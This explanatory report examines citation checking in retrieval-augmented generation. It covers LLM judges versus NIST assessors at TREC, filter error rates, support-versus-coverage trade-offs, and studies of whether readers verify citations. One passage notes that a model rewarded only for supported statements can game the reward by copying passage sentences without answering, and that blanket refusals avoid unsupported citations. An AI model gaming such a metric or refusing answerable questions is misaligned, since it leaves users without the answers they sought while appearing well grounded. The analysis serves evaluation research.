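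GPT-OSS 120B, a newer judge than GPT-4o, was also lenient. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared it with NIST's assessors on 17 questions. The measure was weighted precision, the average score per citation, with 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The model scored nearly every system higher than the assessors did. One system got 0.41 from the assessors and 0.68 from the model, and its rank by share of supported sentences rose from 28th to 16th.

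Even so, the overall rankings were similar, and Upadhyay and colleagues call the model a reliable substitute for ranking systems. Errors on individual citations partly cancel out in such a comparison, but a check inside a product has to be right about each citation. The high ratings that a judge model gave FullCite's citations also deserve caution.

### False acceptances and false rejections in a finished report

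Suppose a system writes 1,000 citations and uses GPT-4o as a filter, with the same rates of agreement as in 2024. Taking the assessors' verdicts as correct, a lenient filter removes only the citations that GPT-4o rates as having no support, while a strict one keeps only those it rates as fully supported:

| Assessors' verdict | No filter | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 408 | 393 | 304 |
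| Partial support | 245 | 217 | 98 |
| No support | 347 | 210 | 59 |
| Citations left | 1,000 | 820 | 461 |

The lenient filter lowers the share of citations without any support from 35% to 26%. The strict filter lowers it to 13%, but it removes more than half of all citations, including a quarter of the fully supported ones.

An unsupported citation that passes a check can do more harm than an unchecked one if the product tells readers that it has verified the citations. Readers can still find this error by opening the source. A false rejection is harder to discover because the claim is missing from the report. If the filter deletes a correct warning that a drug is unsafe for patients over 75, nothing in the report shows that the warning was removed.

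Developers can limit this damage by revising or flagging doubtful claims instead of deleting them. They could also send citations rated as partial support to a person, since people and GPT-4o disagreed most on those. In the table above, this would mean reviewing 359 of the 1,000 citations.

### Well-supported answers that leave things out

Systems can also improve their support scores by writing less or by making safer claims. In the 2025 RAG track, NIST's assessors also measured coverage, the share of a question's subtopics on which an answer fully states at least one key fact. They used 22 questions for coverage and 17 for support, and some of the results were as follows:

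| System | Support (weighted precision) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| auto_selected | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| uema2lab_B4 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The system with the best support had the lowest coverage of the 20 whose coverage the assessors scored by hand, and the one with the best coverage had much weaker support. But lower coverage didn't always come with better support, since uema2lab_B4 had lower coverage than Kun-Third and the same support.

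In *IIUoT at TREC 2025 Retrieval-Augmented Generation Track*, Zhang and Yu describe a system that, like ReClaim, writes the reference before the claim. Software then discards labels that aren't on the list of retrieved passages and deletes sentences without a valid citation. The system's weighted precision was 0.77, against a track median of about 0.40, but it covered only 24% of the subtopics, against a median of 67%.

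Zhang and Yu conclude that their method ensures claims are strictly grounded in the retrieved text, but full grounding would score 1, and their method scored 0.77. Their filter tests only whether a label is valid, so the good support more likely comes from writing the reference first or from making fewer and simpler claims.

The same trade-off affects training. If developers reward a model only for supported statements, it can earn the reward by copying a sentence from a passage without answering the question, much like the shortcut tested in ALCE. The reward therefore also has to depend on how well the answer covers the question. In the VeriCite comparison, APO, which rewards individual sentences, had lower citation F1 than ordinary prompting on all five models, a surprising result for a method meant to improve attribution. But a competing team ran the tests, so the result is weak evidence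 against such rewards in general.

A system that refuses every question has no unsupported citations, so a fair test of abstention also has to count refusals when the passages contain an answer. FullCite refused often on ASQA, which shows how much this can matter.

### Whether readers look at citations

If the system's own check misses an error, only the reader can still catch it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues measured how often people check citations in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025). In March 2024, 303 participants each asked ten of their own questions on a website that used ChatGPT. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant links, which a search engine had found after ChatGPT wrote the answer, and others saw random links from earlier participants' questions.

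Participants checked citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. Of the people who saw citations, 42% checked at least once. "Checking" meant moving the mouse over a citation's number to see the web address, so the share who read the source could be much lower. But people in an experiment have little reason to care about the answers, and might check more when something depends on them.

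Answers with citations received higher trust ratings than answers without them, and five citations did no better than one. According to the abstract, even random citations raised trust. The detailed results are less clear, because participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. Participants who checked the random links gave those answers an average rating of 7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking the links may have removed the increase in trust, but people who were already suspicious may also have been more likely to check.

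Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger, preregistered experiment with 4,927 people in the US for *Human Trust in AI Search*. They showed participants answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, with or without references. References raised trust, and invalid ones raised it as much as valid ones. The effect varied by topic and was significant for three of the nine questions, those on inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI.

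The results may differ because Ding and colleagues' random links often belonged to an obviously different subject, which a reader could see from the address alone. Li and Aral's invalid references included broken and invented links, which may look fine until someone clicks. Neither experiment separately tested links to real pages that are on the right subject but don't support the claim. These are probably harder to notice than either kind of bad link, because both the address and the headline fit.

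A product could show readers the results of its own support check, for example by coloring doubtful sentences. Li and Aral tested a similar design, with colors showing the model's confidence. Trust fell when colors marked only uncertain passages, and fell less when they marked confident ones too. Li and Aral write in their abstract that highlighting reduces trust whether confidence is high or low, but no group saw only high-confidence colors. Lower trust can be the right response to a doubtful claim, but the experiment didn't test whether the colors helped people tell good claims from bad ones.

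### Exact spans and the cost of checking

Checking citations is expensive when they don't mark exact spans. At TREC in 2024, systems could cite up to 20 passages for one sentence, and each passage typically had 500 to 1,000 characters. NIST's budget allowed assessors to read only the first passage cited for each sentence. They also missed facts in the middle or at the end of these passages, which a marked span would have helped them find.

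Showing the source text next to the claim seems to help, at least for people who are already examining the claim. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested a design in which readers open a citation in place, see an excerpt from the source, and can then expand the excerpt's own citations. In a lab study, participants wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims with this design than with a tool for chatting with papers, with similar effort. But revising a claim gives people a reason to read the evidence, which someone looking for a quick answer may not have.

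Earlier research supports this. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can indicate accuracy, reviews experiments in which people often ignored clickable sources but engaged more with evidence displayed in the interface. It also reports that checking sources made people better at deciding when to rely on an answer, though they still relied on some wrong answers.

Readers who check the citations in a random tenth of answers can expect to catch at most a tenth of the errors, however clear the source text is. Readers who check the claims they doubt will do better, but a fluent sentence with a plausible source gives them little reason for doubt. Exact spans therefore help most when someone, such as a lawyer preparing a court filing, has to check every citation. For everyone else, the system's own check matters more, even though it misses many errors.
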